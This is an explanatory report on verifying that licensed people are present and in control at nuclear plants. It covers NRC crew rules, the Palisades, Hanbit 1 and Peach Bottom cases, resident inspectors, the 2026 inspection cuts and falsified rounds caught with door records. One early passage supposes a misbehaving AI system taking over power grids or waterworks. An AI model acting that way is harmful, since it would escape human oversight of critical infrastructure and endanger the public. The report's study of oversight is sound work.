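# Verifying that people are present and in control at critical facilities

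## What a staffing rule requires and what an inspector can check

Governments let some dangerous machines run only while qualified people attend them. Staffing rules for nuclear reactors, merchant ships and heavy trucks set who must be on duty, what licence they need and often how long they may work. The owner is the company that runs the facility and is responsible to the regulator for following these rules. The operator is the person at the equipment. The regulator, usually a government agency, has to find out whether the owner follows them.

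An inspector sees a plant for only a small part of the hours it runs, and for the rest has to rely on records such as rosters, signatures and door-card swipes. Counting the operators and checking their licences is a start, but it doesn't prove that a required operator is running the plant. The person at the controls may be asleep, may be a colleague of the licence holder, or may be using a panel that a computer elsewhere overrides.

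For most of industrial history, a running plant was decent evidence that somebody was running it. Software weakens that evidence. An owner whose software can hold a process steady saves money by reducing the operator's job to signing the log, and the plant's output looks the same as if the operator were running the process. The difference shows only when the software meets something it cannot handle or goes wrong itself. Some proposals for reducing the risks of advanced AI would keep people in control of power grids, waterworks and similar infrastructure so that a misbehaving AI system could not take them over. An operator who only signs the log gives no such protection.

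### The American rule for reactor crews

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has one of the world's most exact staffing rules. It published the rule in July 1983, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Until then, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), its regulations had required only a licensed senior operator on site or on call and one licensed person at the controls.

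The rule is 10 CFR 50.54(m), which is paragraph (m) of section 50.54 in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its current text is in *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* on eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. A site with one reactor in operation must have at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift. Senior operators hold a higher licence that allows them to direct the others. While the reactor is in cold shutdown or refuelling, one of each is enough. The required staffing rises more slowly than the number of reactors. Two reactors running from a single control room need two senior operators and three operators, and three reactors running from three control rooms need four senior operators and six operators.

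The minimum crew sizes are head counts for the whole site and do not put anyone in a particular room. A separate clause requires a senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor is operating and, in addition, a licensed person "present at the controls" of each fueled reactor at all times. So when a one-reactor site is operating, two of the four people in the minimum crew must be in the control room, and the other two may be elsewhere on the premises. An inspector who finds four licensed people on the roster has checked only the head count, not whether the required two are in the control room.

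Other paragraphs of the same section restrict who may operate equipment. With one listed exception, the owner may not let anyone without a licence move the controls, which the regulation defines narrowly as the mechanisms that directly affect the reactor's power or reactivity (the state of its chain reaction). Anyone who operates other equipment that could affect the power needs the "knowledge and consent" of the licensed person at the controls. It is hard to see how an inspector could check this last requirement afterwards except by asking, because it depends on what someone knew at the time.

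Part 53, a new and optional licensing route for commercial reactors, drops the fixed crew numbers. The NRC's commissioners voted to finalize it on March 26, 2026, according to *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The owner proposes its own minimum crew in a staffing plan, which the NRC approves or rejects (eCFR, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*). Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that "generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones at plants whose design can deal with accidents without human action.

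Part 53 requires licensed operators to be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately "from their location", which need not be a control room. Under NRC guidance, reviewers should expect plans in which staff monitor the plant on portable devices, even off site, or run several sites from one room. At such a plant, an empty chair in the control room doesn't show that nobody is in control, so the inspector has to check whether the link between the person and the reactor works.

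Part 53 also gives software a formal role. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows only licensed people to move the controls, with an exception for load following, which eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines as a plant automatically changing its output to match demand in response to outside signals. A plant may do this if a licensed person, an automatic protection system or an automated control system can immediately refuse an unsafe demand. The owner must also write down which functions people perform and which are automated, so an inspector can at least check the plant against that division.

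The 1983 table still governs reactors licensed under the older rules. A much larger rewrite of those rules has been under way since July 2026, but Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* lists no change to the table in its summary of the major measures.

### Six properties and five kinds of evidence

"Really running the plant" covers several facts, and it is easy to mistake proof of one for proof of another. Presence means that a person is at the required place at the required time. Identity means that this person is the one whose licence the owner is relying on. Identity is easier to check at reactors because, under the licensing rules in the eCFR, the NRC itself issues every operator's licence, so an inspector need not trust the owner's list.

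An operator must be healthy and sober and must not have worked too long. Both fitness and hours can be hard to check. The NRC limits working hours but lets owners waive a limit if four conditions hold, according to NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*, so an overlong week on a timesheet may be a violation or may be covered by a waiver recorded elsewhere. The regulator often knows only what the owner has told it about an operator's health. NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists a March 2021 citation of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona for giving the agency incomplete and inaccurate information about a reactor operator's medical fitness.

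Attention means being awake and watching. The 1983 table does not distinguish four alert people from four sleeping ones, and in 1987 the NRC found that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on shift. Competence is the ability to do the right thing when it matters. A licence is evidence of competence, but it becomes weaker evidence over time. Under a rule in the eCFR, an operator who has not worked enough shifts must work 40 hours under a qualified colleague, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming duty. The owner's representative certifies that the 40 hours took place.

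The sixth property is control, which requires that the operator's commands reach the machinery and that nothing else can overrule them unnoticed. A person can have the other five properties without control, and it becomes the most important of the six once software can run the plant.

An inspector can check these six requirements with five kinds of evidence. Observation is looking, in person or by camera. Human-made records are what people write down, such as rosters, shift logs and handover notes. Machine-made records come from equipment that records events automatically, such as door readers or the plant computer. Tests make a person or a system respond, such as a drug test, a simulator exercise or an alarm that the operator must acknowledge. Design audits examine drawings, wiring, software and networks to find out which commands can reach the machinery and from where.

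| Property | Most direct evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Observation; machine-made records, such as door-card data | Human-made records, such as rosters |
| Identity | Observation together with a licence check | Door-card data, which identify the card and not its holder; signatures |
| Fitness and hours | Medical, drug and alcohol tests; machine-made records of hours | Timesheets; observation |
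| Attention | Observation; tests that demand a response | Machine-made records of what the operator did |
| Competence | Tests, on a simulator or at the plant | Observation; training records and licences |
| Control | Design audits; tests in which the operator takes over or stops the machine | Machine-made records of where commands came from |

These assignments are rough, and someone who knows a particular plant well could dispute several of them. But the bottom row differs from the others. An inspector could watch an operator for a month without learning whether a second route to the valves exists, because there is nothing to see if nobody has used it.

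The kinds of evidence also cover different periods. An inspector's visit is good evidence about the hours of the visit, when people may well behave better than usual. Records cover every hour of the year, but people have falsified them, which makes checking a log against an independent record very useful. A design audit remains valid until somebody changes the software.

### Palisades: a qualified replacement and no handover

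At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the reactor operator on duty left the controls without handing over to a qualified person or getting permission from the control room supervisor. Another qualified person then took over. The owner, Entergy, went to mediation with the NRC in December 2011, and the NRC issued an order on January 25, 2012.

Most of the six properties seem to have been met here. The reactor had a licensed operator before the gap and a qualified one after it, and a head count at either moment would probably have found nothing wrong. Presence failed for as long as the post was empty (the NRC's summary gives no figure). Continuity also failed, and the list of properties doesn't capture it well. An operator who takes over without a handover doesn't know which alarms are old, what test is under way or what the last person was about to do.

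Hardly any routine evidence would have caught this. A roster would have been correct. Door-card data might have shown when the operator left, if the operator passed a reader, but not whether two people spoke first. The people in the room knew, so detection depended on one of them reporting it.

In the settlement, Entergy agreed to turn the event into a case study for licensed operators at all its plants, assess the safety culture of the operations department, look for stressful or complex work in its plans for the next refuelling, and tell the NRC how it would monitor the operator involved. In return, the NRC proposed no fine and issued no notice of violation. The item about stressful work suggests that strain on the crew contributed to the event, though the summary does not state this. If so, the empty post was a symptom of a problem with fitness for duty.

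### Hanbit 1: an unlicensed hand on the rods

The second case is more serious, and it is easy to misreport. On the morning of May 10, 2019, staff at Hanbit 1, a South Korean reactor returning from maintenance, were measuring how strongly its control rods damp the chain reaction. *Auxiliary feedwater system actuation and manual reactor trip*, an event report reposted by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear power, gives the technical account. An operating error left one rod out of line with its intended position. While staff were investigating, a rod assembly stuck. They then carelessly withdrew a whole bank of rods, and at 10:31 power jumped to 18.06%, against a limit of 5% for the test. The main feedwater supply cut out and backup pumps started automatically.

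The plant's rules required an immediate shutdown. The operator instead drove the rods back in, and power fell to zero. The formal shutdown came about 11 hours later.

Press accounts report that the reactor kept running for almost 12 hours, and *Hanbit-1 Shutdown / South Korea Says It Has Expanded Investigation* (Dalton, 2019) attributes that figure to the Korean regulator. The figure correctly describes the breach, since the unit should have come off line at once, but it could mislead readers into thinking the reactor ran at 18% power for 12 hours. The event report records no radiation exposure, no release and no effect on plant safety, but the event is still rated Level 2 on the seven-level international scale of nuclear events.

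Nuclear Engineering International reported that month that investigators had obtained testimony that someone without an operator's licence had moved the rods. They had also found evidence that the licensed head of power generation, who was supposed to supervise the test, had not given adequate instructions or oversight. The owner, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, shut the reactor down only when experts from the state's nuclear safety institute arrived in the afternoon and ordered it to. The company said staff "hadn't known that it was necessary to immediately shut down the reactor".

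Staff were present at Hanbit, including a licensed supervisor. They also mostly had control, in the narrow sense that the reactor responded to commands. One rod assembly stuck for a time, but the bank rose when staff withdrew it, and power fell to zero when the operator drove the rods back in. However, the wrong person was operating the rods, and the supervision failed in a way that falls somewhere between inattention and incompetence. In a separate failure of competence, nobody recognised that the limit they had just exceeded required a shutdown.

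Instruments can record a power level to two decimal places, but the name of the person at the rods came from testimony. The event report, as reposted, describes a "reactor operator" who misunderstood how to move the rods and does not mention a missing licence. Someone reading only the technical record would have classed the case as a training problem.

Korean law let an unlicensed person operate a reactor under the direction of a licensed supervisor, according to Moon's September 2020 news report, *Bill Proposed to Ban Unqualified Operators from Nuclear Reactors*. Finding an unlicensed person operating the control rods therefore did not establish a violation. Investigators also had to show that the supervision was not real, which depended on what the supervisor had said and noticed over a few minutes. The penalty for a violation was up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won,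 then about $8,400.

The bill that Moon describes would have limited reactor operation to licence holders. Such a rule is much easier to verify, since an inspector only has to check licences. It is less clear whether the rule would have prevented the event at Hanbit, where the supervisor had a licence and the reactor still stayed on line until the experts came.

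## Inspectors stationed at the plant

At Hanbit, the owner shut the reactor down only after government experts arrived in the afternoon. A regulator can avoid that wait by keeping its own staff at the plant, as the NRC has done since the 1970s. These resident inspectors have an office on site and may enter the control room without asking, so they can check whether operators are present and awake. At Peach Bottom, however, they failed to notice operators sleeping on duty for at least five months. In 2026 the NRC voted to cut its inspection hours by more than a third.

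### Two inspectors per site

Inspectors used to travel from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at plants, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. In a two-year trial that began in June 1974, two inspectors were posted where they could cover four sites between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the idea in 1977 and started with 20 sites. By November 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, it planned to have 174 resident inspectors by the end of fiscal 1981.

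The number has not grown since. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, a fact sheet from December 2022, gives a total of about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a chapter of the agency's inspection manual, sets the current staffing policy of two residents at a site with one or two reactors and three at a site with three.

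If two resident inspectors each work 40 hours a week and never overlap, they cover 80 of the week's 168 hours, and much of their work takes them away from the control room. On a typical day, according to the fact sheet, residents read the operators' logbook, watch operators change the state of the plant, observe tests and repairs, and ask employees whether they have safety concerns. They also check the owner's records of past problems to see whether anyone fixed them. The manual gives watching people work priority over reading procedures and records.

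At least one inspector should normally be on site every weekday. The manual sets a minimum of 50 inspection hours per site per year for nights, weekends and holidays, which the NRC calls "deep backshift". Inspectors should make these visits unpredictable and stay for several hours each time. Visits by regional staff count towards the minimum. Weekends and weeknights between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. add up to more than 5,600 hours a year, so the minimum covers less than 1% of them.

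Inspectors take what the manual calls a "smart" sample rather than a random one, concentrating on whatever could do the most harm. This makes sense for pumps and valves. A random sample would have an advantage for checking a crew's conduct, because the NRC could use it to estimate how often operators are inattentive.

### Access without warning

An inspector who must wait for an escort gives control room staff time to prepare. In August 1979 the NRC therefore required plant owners to give inspectors immediate access, on the same terms as regular employees, so that they could make what it called "unfettered reviews of work in progress". One objector called this a warrantless search of the kind the Supreme Court had struck down in 1978. The NRC replied that every licence holder has consented in advance to lawful inspection.

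Owners must also ensure that nobody announces an inspector's arrival or presence unless the inspector asks for it (FindLaw, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*). The NRC has cited plants where workers tipped off their colleagues, according to an NRC article reposted by Kearney (2017). The NRC does announce most visits by regional teams beforehand, partly so that the owner can have documents and staff ready.

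Inspectors posted at a plant don't automatically have this freedom. Japan's regulator also keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, but their main safety inspections used to take place about four times a year, during periods the owner knew in advance. In April 2020, a reform that drew on the American system gave them free access to sites and records at any time.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company would host embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Those evaluators' access will depend on a voluntary promise, whereas a resident inspector has a legal right to enter unannounced and reports to an agency that can order a shutdown.

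Resident inspectors usually live near the plant and deal with the same people for years, which could make them reluctant to challenge those people. The NRC discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees, and they must disclose any earlier relationship with the plant's staff or contractors. They may not recommend a consultant to the owner or advise it on its draft documents. A resident should normally spend at least four years on other assignments before returning to a former site.

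The NRC also limits how long a resident may stay, but it has loosened the limit. In December 1987 a commissioner met residents who strongly opposed a new five-year limit, according to notes filed with Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988). He told them that moving every three to five years was healthy for them and for the programme. The limit was seven years in the 2022 fact sheet and is ten in the current manual. The agency has had a working group on recruiting and keeping residents, which may explain the longer tours. Inspectors learn more about a plant during a long tour, but its staff also have more time to learn their habits.

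### Peach Bottom, 1987

On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office received a tip that control room operators at Peach Bottom, which had two working reactors, were sleeping on duty. The next day the office began an almost continuous watch of the control room. *Peach Bottom Shift Inspection Watch List* (Cowgill, 1987) lists the schedule, which generally kept one inspector there at all times.

Over the following weekend an investigator interviewed people about the allegations. In *OI and Region I Cooperation on Peach Bottom*, Victor Stello (1987), the agency's most senior staff official, credited those interviews with establishing an immediate danger to health and safety. He did not mention anything that the inspectors in the control room had seen. This is unsurprising, since operators have a strong reason to stay awake when an inspector is beside them.

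On March 31 the NRC ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already down for refuelling. According to the NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987), operators, senior operators and shift supervisors had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties over at least five months, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Managers at every level of the plant either knew and condoned it or should have known. Staff had also played video games and at times left the control room area unattended, according to Stello. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reports that an NRC official testified that April that three of a shift's four operators had once dozed at the same time as their superintendent.

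In 1988 the NRC proposed that record fine, against a previous high of $900,000. It also announced fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 current or former operators, the first it had imposed on individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The long shutdown must have cost the company far more than the fine. The commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to lift the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Unit 2 stayed shut down until May 22 and Unit 3 until December 11 that year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

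By then the company had replaced the plant's whole chain of operations managers and started promoting people for performance instead of seniority. It also planned a new shift rotation and less comfortable chairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

*Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Gutierrez, 1987) records a claim the company's lawyer made to the NRC that an operator had twice had to wake an inspector during a night shift. The NRC's internal investigators interviewed the people on that shift. The operator had seen the inspector's eyes close and his chin drop to his chest, but couldn't say whether he was asleep. The inspector said he had grown very tired at about 5 a.m. and left the room to revive himself, as his instructions allowed.

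The investigators then obtained the plant's door records for the two inspectors on duty. At least one had been in the control room from 11:25 p.m. to 6:36 a.m., except for a 27-minute gap. They concluded that the evidence did not substantiate the claim. Door records can establish where inspectors or operators were, but not whether they were awake. An inspector sent to look for sleeping operators had trouble staying alert himself, so the night shift probably contributed to the sleeping, along with the poor discipline that the NRC blamed.

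### Why the residents had not found it

An operator sleeping on duty is one of the easiest violations to see, yet the NRC learned of this from a tip. In its documents, the agency mostly blames the company, and the reasons its own inspectors missed it have to be pieced together.

Much of the explanation is that the people who should have reported the sleeping were involved in it. Lists of failures in the same file as the Gutierrez memo record that shift superintendents, the most senior people on each shift, took part in improper activities, tolerated them in others, and told neither their own managers nor the NRC. Plant managers who knew about the inattention did not report it either. The company discouraged its quality assurance department, which was supposed to be independent, from identifying problems with management. A resident inspector who asked any of these people about the night shift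 would have learned nothing useful.

The timing made a chance discovery unlikely. Today's minimum of 50 hours of off-hours inspection a year, in visits of about four hours, would mean a dozen visits a year and perhaps five in the five months at issue. An inspector would still have to arrive before the crew woke up. The ban on announcing inspectors may not have existed yet. It probably dates from October 1988, while Peach Bottom was still shut, because an archived NRC copy of the access rule lists an amendment that month.

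More resident inspectors would have helped only up to a point. By early 1988 Peach Bottom had three, when most two-reactor sites had two. The NRC (1988) reported 335 hours of resident inspection there between January 1 and February 5, including some outside normal hours. That is at most 39% of the period, assuming no two inspectors ever worked at the same time, and those hours were for the whole plant, not just the control room.

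The NRC also had a warning. In June 1985 an inspector from the regional office, there for a leak test on the other reactor, was in the control room at about 6:15 a.m. and saw the Unit 3 operator in his chair with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator denied being asleep and said he had been trying to trick the inspector. NRC testimony to Maryland's congressional delegation in February 1988, also in the Gutierrez file, describes the response as an enforcement conference and "appropriate personnel action". In June 1986 the agency fined the company $200,000 for errors by four licensed operators and described a pattern of inattention to detail and a complacent staff.

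The NRC had seen one operator who appeared to be asleep at the end of a night shift, and had separately concluded that the crews were careless. It seems to have treated the sighting as one person's misconduct. A series of unannounced night visits in 1985 might have found more, though nobody can know whether the sleeping was already common. The sleeping was exposed by a tip in March 1987, and the NRC learned through allegations in 2007 that the plant's security guards were sleeping too. Part of a resident inspector's value is therefore in being someone a worried employee can approach, though the 1987 tip went to the regional office.

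### The cut of 2026

Every American reactor receives a minimum amount of inspection, called baseline inspection, however well it performs. On March 25, 2026, the NRC's commissioners voted to reduce it. Together with changes made in 2025 and security changes then proposed, the vote would cut baseline hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical two-reactor site previously received about 2,012 hours a year, so roughly 1,250 would remain.

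The cut began in July 2025, when the NRC told inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks in each procedure instead of a typical number. The 2026 vote abolished five procedures that resident inspectors used and moved their most important parts into others. One of the five covered modifications to the plant, including their effects on control room displays. Inspectors need this kind of check to learn whether a change in equipment has weakened the operator's control, so their ability to detect such problems depends heavily on how thoroughly the remaining procedures cover it.

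The biggest reductions are to inspections by visiting teams. Engineering inspections took about 280 hours a year, and the NRC's staff proposed a single annual inspection of 175 hours. The commissioners instead chose one inspection every three years, or about 58 hours a year (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The staff also wanted to merge the work of the team that checks whether owners find and fix their own problems into other inspections. The commissioners kept that team, but with two members instead of four and a visit every three years instead of every two. Security inspection shrinks by about half, including changes to mock-attack tests, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

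Resident inspectors will stay, with at least two at every operating plant, and will take on some of the regional teams' work. Inspectors will work remotely where documents and interviews are enough. A remote inspector can read a roster or a training file but cannot notice that an operator is drowsy.

The NRC was under legal pressure to make the change, because the ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to find efficiencies in its oversight and a presidential order of May 2025 required it to reduce unnecessary burdens. Michael King, the agency's senior staff official, argued in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) that plants had become safer much faster than inspection had shrunk. Events that could have led towards a damaged reactor core had fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and emergency shutdowns since 2020 were at about half the rate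 of the early 2000s. Serious inspection findings had fallen by about 70%, but inspection hours had dropped only 7%.

A formal dissent from inside the agency, which the NRC has not published, opposed the part of the plan that raises the threshold for writing up an inspector's finding. Owners must still correct everything that inspectors find, but fewer minor problems will appear in reports. Under the manual, inspectors and their managers don't track findings they class as minor, although inspectors may include them in a review of trends twice a year. A sleeping operator would surely be written up under any threshold, but the small lapses that suggest a careless crew might not be. At Peach Bottom, such lapses were among the few signs the NRC had before the tip.

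The safety figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Emergency shutdowns and near-accidents depend heavily on equipment and luck, and a crew that sleeps through a quiet night adds nothing to either count. The number of inspection findings depends partly on how much inspecting is done. King acknowledges that the least serious findings hit a low in 2020 because the pandemic disrupted inspections, and he gave that category less weight for this and other reasons. He also concedes that nobody can calculate exactly how many hours the NRC needs to judge a plant. Safety improved while inspection stayed almost constant, which fits his view that the NRC was inspecting more than it needed to, but fits equally well with the view that steady inspection helped cause the improvement.

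In the plan's favour, inspectors had found few problems using the abolished procedures, and most of the hours saved had not been spent watching operators. If resident inspectors keep visiting the control room, the NRC may lose little of its ability to check that operators are present and attentive. Its ability to check that they are in control will probably suffer more, because that depends on engineers who study how the plant works.

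The rewritten manual took effect on July 1, 2026, which is too recent for results. It still describes on-site inspection as the most effective method and keeps the weekday coverage and the 50 off-hours. The commissioners ordered that the new engineering inspections be reviewed after 24 months, along with a wider assessment that should finish in December 2028. They also told the staff to adjust the programme if safety declines significantly. Further changes will not normally need a commission vote, according to Morgan Lewis, so the programme could shrink or grow again with less public notice.

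The promise of two resident inspectors covers only today's large reactors. The NRC has not yet decided whether the next generation of reactors needs residents at all. Staff may monitor some of those plants from another site, so a resident could look around the whole plant without meeting the person in charge of the reactor.

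## False records of rounds, patrols and control-room entry

Many of the records an inspector has to rely on come from rounds, which are scheduled walks through the plant. On a round, an operator reads instruments, looks for leaks, smoke and other trouble, and logs the results. Operators without an NRC licence do many of the rounds. Most rounds turn up nothing wrong, so an operator who skips one and writes "satisfactory" will usually be right about the equipment, even though he is lying about having checked it.

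An operator who signs a line of a log is claiming that he went to that place himself at about that time, read the instrument, and wrote down the value it showed. The signature proves only that somebody signed, and the value proves little more, because an operator can copy it from the previous shift. His visit is easier to cross-check, because the security department's computer stores the door-card data, which the operators who fill in the log don't control.

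### Seabrook, March 1992

On March 1, 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared an unlicensed operator's log with door-card data, as part of a company programme to check that staff did their assigned work. The operator had marked several areas "SAT", for satisfactory, but the computer had no record of an entry to some of them, according to the NRC's *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992).

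The company set up an independent team, which reviewed records dating back to the plant's full-power licence and found more discrepancies. Some violated the plant's technical specifications, the binding operating limits attached to its licence, and some involved licensed operators.

Two plants in Connecticut then ran random checks. Millstone's owner found that several unlicensed operators had not completed rounds they had logged, and it widened the check to everyone in that job. Haddam Neck had found nothing by late April, but that result is hard to interpret because the NRC doesn't give the number of entries checked. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, the company was already comparing door records with logged rounds at random, and it found that several operators had falsified logs of routine rounds. At the three plants with false logs, at least one person lost his job, several resigned and others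 were suspended.

The NRC's notice of April 1992 told owners about these cases but required nothing of them. It reminded workers that records must be complete and accurate, and that since August 1991 the agency could act directly against unlicensed people who deliberately cause a violation. The notice also described a case that door data would probably not have revealed. In January 1992, two technicians at the Vogtle plant in Georgia did not properly follow the procedure for testing instruments that help trigger an emergency shutdown, then invented the data for the calibration sheet.

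### What the nationwide check found

The NRC next sent its inspectors Temporary Instruction 2515/115, which told them to evaluate how well each owner could obtain accurate log readings from its operators. It reported the results to all owners in October 1993 in Generic Letter 93-03, *Verification of Plant Records*. At about 30 of the roughly 70 US nuclear plant sites, at least one log entry disagreed with the door computer's records.

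The figure is a poor measure of how common false entries were. One skipped room among thousands of entries was enough to put a site on the list. A site with few card readers could stay off the list despite many more false entries, because there were fewer card records to check the logs against. Some owners also enlarged their samples after the first mismatch, which made further mismatches more likely. The NRC warned that these differences made it difficult to compare plants.

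Owners found that some unlicensed operators believed their signature meant only that somebody had done the round, so they could sign for a colleague's round without thinking of it as a lie. Several owners found that when a shift required more than one round, operators did the first rigorously and the second much less formally. Many operators were finishing certain rounds much faster than managers expected. Radiation protection technicians and contractors hired to watch for fires had also left false or incomplete records.

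Managers at one plant discovered that operators could not reasonably complete the required rounds in the time allowed, because the schedule did not account for putting on and taking off protective clothing at each contaminated area. An operator there could hand in an incomplete log or a false one. A cross-check would have pointed to individual operators, although the people who wrote the schedule were at fault.

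The NRC issued a notice of violation, without a fine, to every owner with falsified logs. It took no action against individuals because their employers had already disciplined them. Penalties for licensed operators ranged from unpaid leave to dismissal. The NRC was lenient because owners had found the violations on their own initiative or in audits after the 1992 notice, and had fixed the weaknesses. This leniency probably helped bring false logs to light, since an owner who expects a fine for every mismatch has a reason not to look. The NRC also said that deliberate falsification could in future lead to action against the person responsible.

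The letter described steps others had taken, such as explaining what a signature means, auditing rounds periodically and checking that the rounds fit the time available. It required no action, and owners could still choose whether to compare logs with door data.

### Checking one round against the doors

In a hypothetical round, an operator leaves the control room at 2 a.m. and inspects five rooms. The door readers record entries but not exits.

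| Room | Time in the log | Entry recorded at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator A | 02:10 | 02:08 |
| Diesel generator B | 02:20 | None |
| Switchgear | 02:30 | 02:29 |
| Batteries | 02:40 | 02:30 |
| Pumps | 02:50 | Door has no reader |

The first line agrees, allowing for clocks that differ by a minute or two. An inspector can estimate that difference from other entries before drawing conclusions.

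The second line is the obvious problem, but it may have an innocent explanation. The operator may have followed a colleague through the door without using his own card. The reader may have failed, or there may be a second door between the two diesel rooms. The inspector should look at everyone's entries, not just the operator's. If a fire watch opened the door at 02:19, the inspector can ask that person who else came in. If no card opened the door all night, the operator cannot have followed a colleague in. The inspector should also check whether the reader worked that night and whether the logged temperature agrees with the plant computer.

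The third and fourth lines together show that the operator spent less than a minute in the switchgear room, where he was supposed to inspect the electrical cabinets. He entered it at 02:29 and the battery room at 02:30. His log entry for the battery room is ten minutes after he entered it. He may have stayed that long, or he may have written all the times afterwards at neat intervals. The pump room entry can't be checked because the door has no reader, and an operator who knows which doors have readers would know this.

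A mismatch between a log entry and the door records is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the entry is false. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 log entries, of which 10 are false and have no matching door record. If 2% of the honest entries also have no match, because people follow each other through doors or readers fail, the inspector will flag all 10 false entries and about 20 honest ones. An owner who disciplined everyone on that list would mostly punish people who had done their job.

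Repeated missing traces are stronger evidence of skipped rounds than a single one. If an honest operator has a 2% chance of leaving no trace on each visit, the chance that this happens on five or more of ten visits to the same room is less than one in a million. This assumes that the misses are unrelated. An operator who always walks his rounds with the same colleague, and lets the colleague swipe, would produce the same pattern without skipping anything, so somebody still has to ask him about it.

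### Fire watches and rounds since 2011

Later cases have often involved fire watches. When a plant's fire protection equipment is out of service, the owner may have to send someone through the area, typically every hour, to look for smoke or flames. Skipping a fire watch is worse than skipping a check on a working pump, because the patrol replaces equipment that isn't working.

The NRC found that four contract workers at the Farley plant in Alabama skipped hourly fire watches between September and December 2011 and recorded them as done. It also found that fire watches at Pilgrim in Massachusetts were missed on multiple occasions between June 2012 and June 2014, and that someone initialled the log sheets for them. An hourly fire watch at one room should produce 24 entries a day on a door computer. If the doors had readers, a simple program could have flagged a missed visit within the hour.

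The case at Waterford in Louisiana, which the NRC settled in 2016, involved more senior staff. Seven people had skipped watches and falsified their logs. The NRC concluded that a supervisor who was told about the suspected falsification deliberately failed to act on it. A manager also gave incomplete and inaccurate information about a contract fire watch's trustworthiness to the official who reviewed access to the plant. As at Peach Bottom, some of the people who should have reported the violation took part in it.

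In May 2015, nobody performed certain hourly watches in a diesel building and an electrical room at Browns Ferry in Alabama. The NRC proposed a $140,000 fine, and its summary does not mention false logs. At the Robinson plant in South Carolina, employees skipped hourly checks of two emergency diesel rooms in 2017 and recorded them as done. The owner, Duke Energy, agreed to retrain staff there and at its five other nuclear plants, Insurance Journal (2020) reported.

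Vogtle, where the two technicians had invented data in 1992, had a larger case in 2016. From August to October, at least 13 unlicensed operators failed to complete rounds and entered data showing that they had. The NRC (2018) proposed a fine of $145,000. With so many operators involved, this was more likely a common practice at the plant than a coincidence of individual misconduct. The false entries were made in an electronic log. Such a log can record when someone typed an entry, but not where that person was, unless the operator has to scan a tag fixed to the equipment.

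The NRC found no actual safety consequences at Vogtle and knew of no equipment problem that the operators had missed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the rounds are meant to catch rare faults early.

Fines in these cases depend partly on who finds the violation. NRC inspectors discovered the false rounds at Vogtle. At Waterford, where operators repeatedly failed to tour all the required areas, the NRC issued a notice in 2019 but no fine, and gave the owner credit for finding and correcting the problem. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report Calendar Year 2021* explains that the agency regards a high share of notices without fines as a good sign, evidence that most owners find and correct their own violations. In 2025, 79% of the agency's more serious enforcement actions were notices without fines, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated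 Enforcement Actions* (2026).

Credit for self-discovery suits this violation well because the owner already holds both the logs and the door data and can compare them more easily than an inspector can. The weakness of such credit is that the owner also decides how hard to look, and a plant that never compares the two records has nothing to report.

More recent cases concern other kinds of record. In August 2024 the NRC cited the Hatch plant in Georgia over its records of radiation and contamination surveys. The American Nuclear Society reported that a senior operator at Quad Cities in Illinois wilfully failed to keep complete and accurate records of an incident in March 2023. The NRC's *2026 Reactor Actions* (2026) listed only one case by March 11, which concerned pump maintenance. The lack of recent cases about skipped rounds could mean that operators have stopped skipping them, or that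 fewer people are checking.

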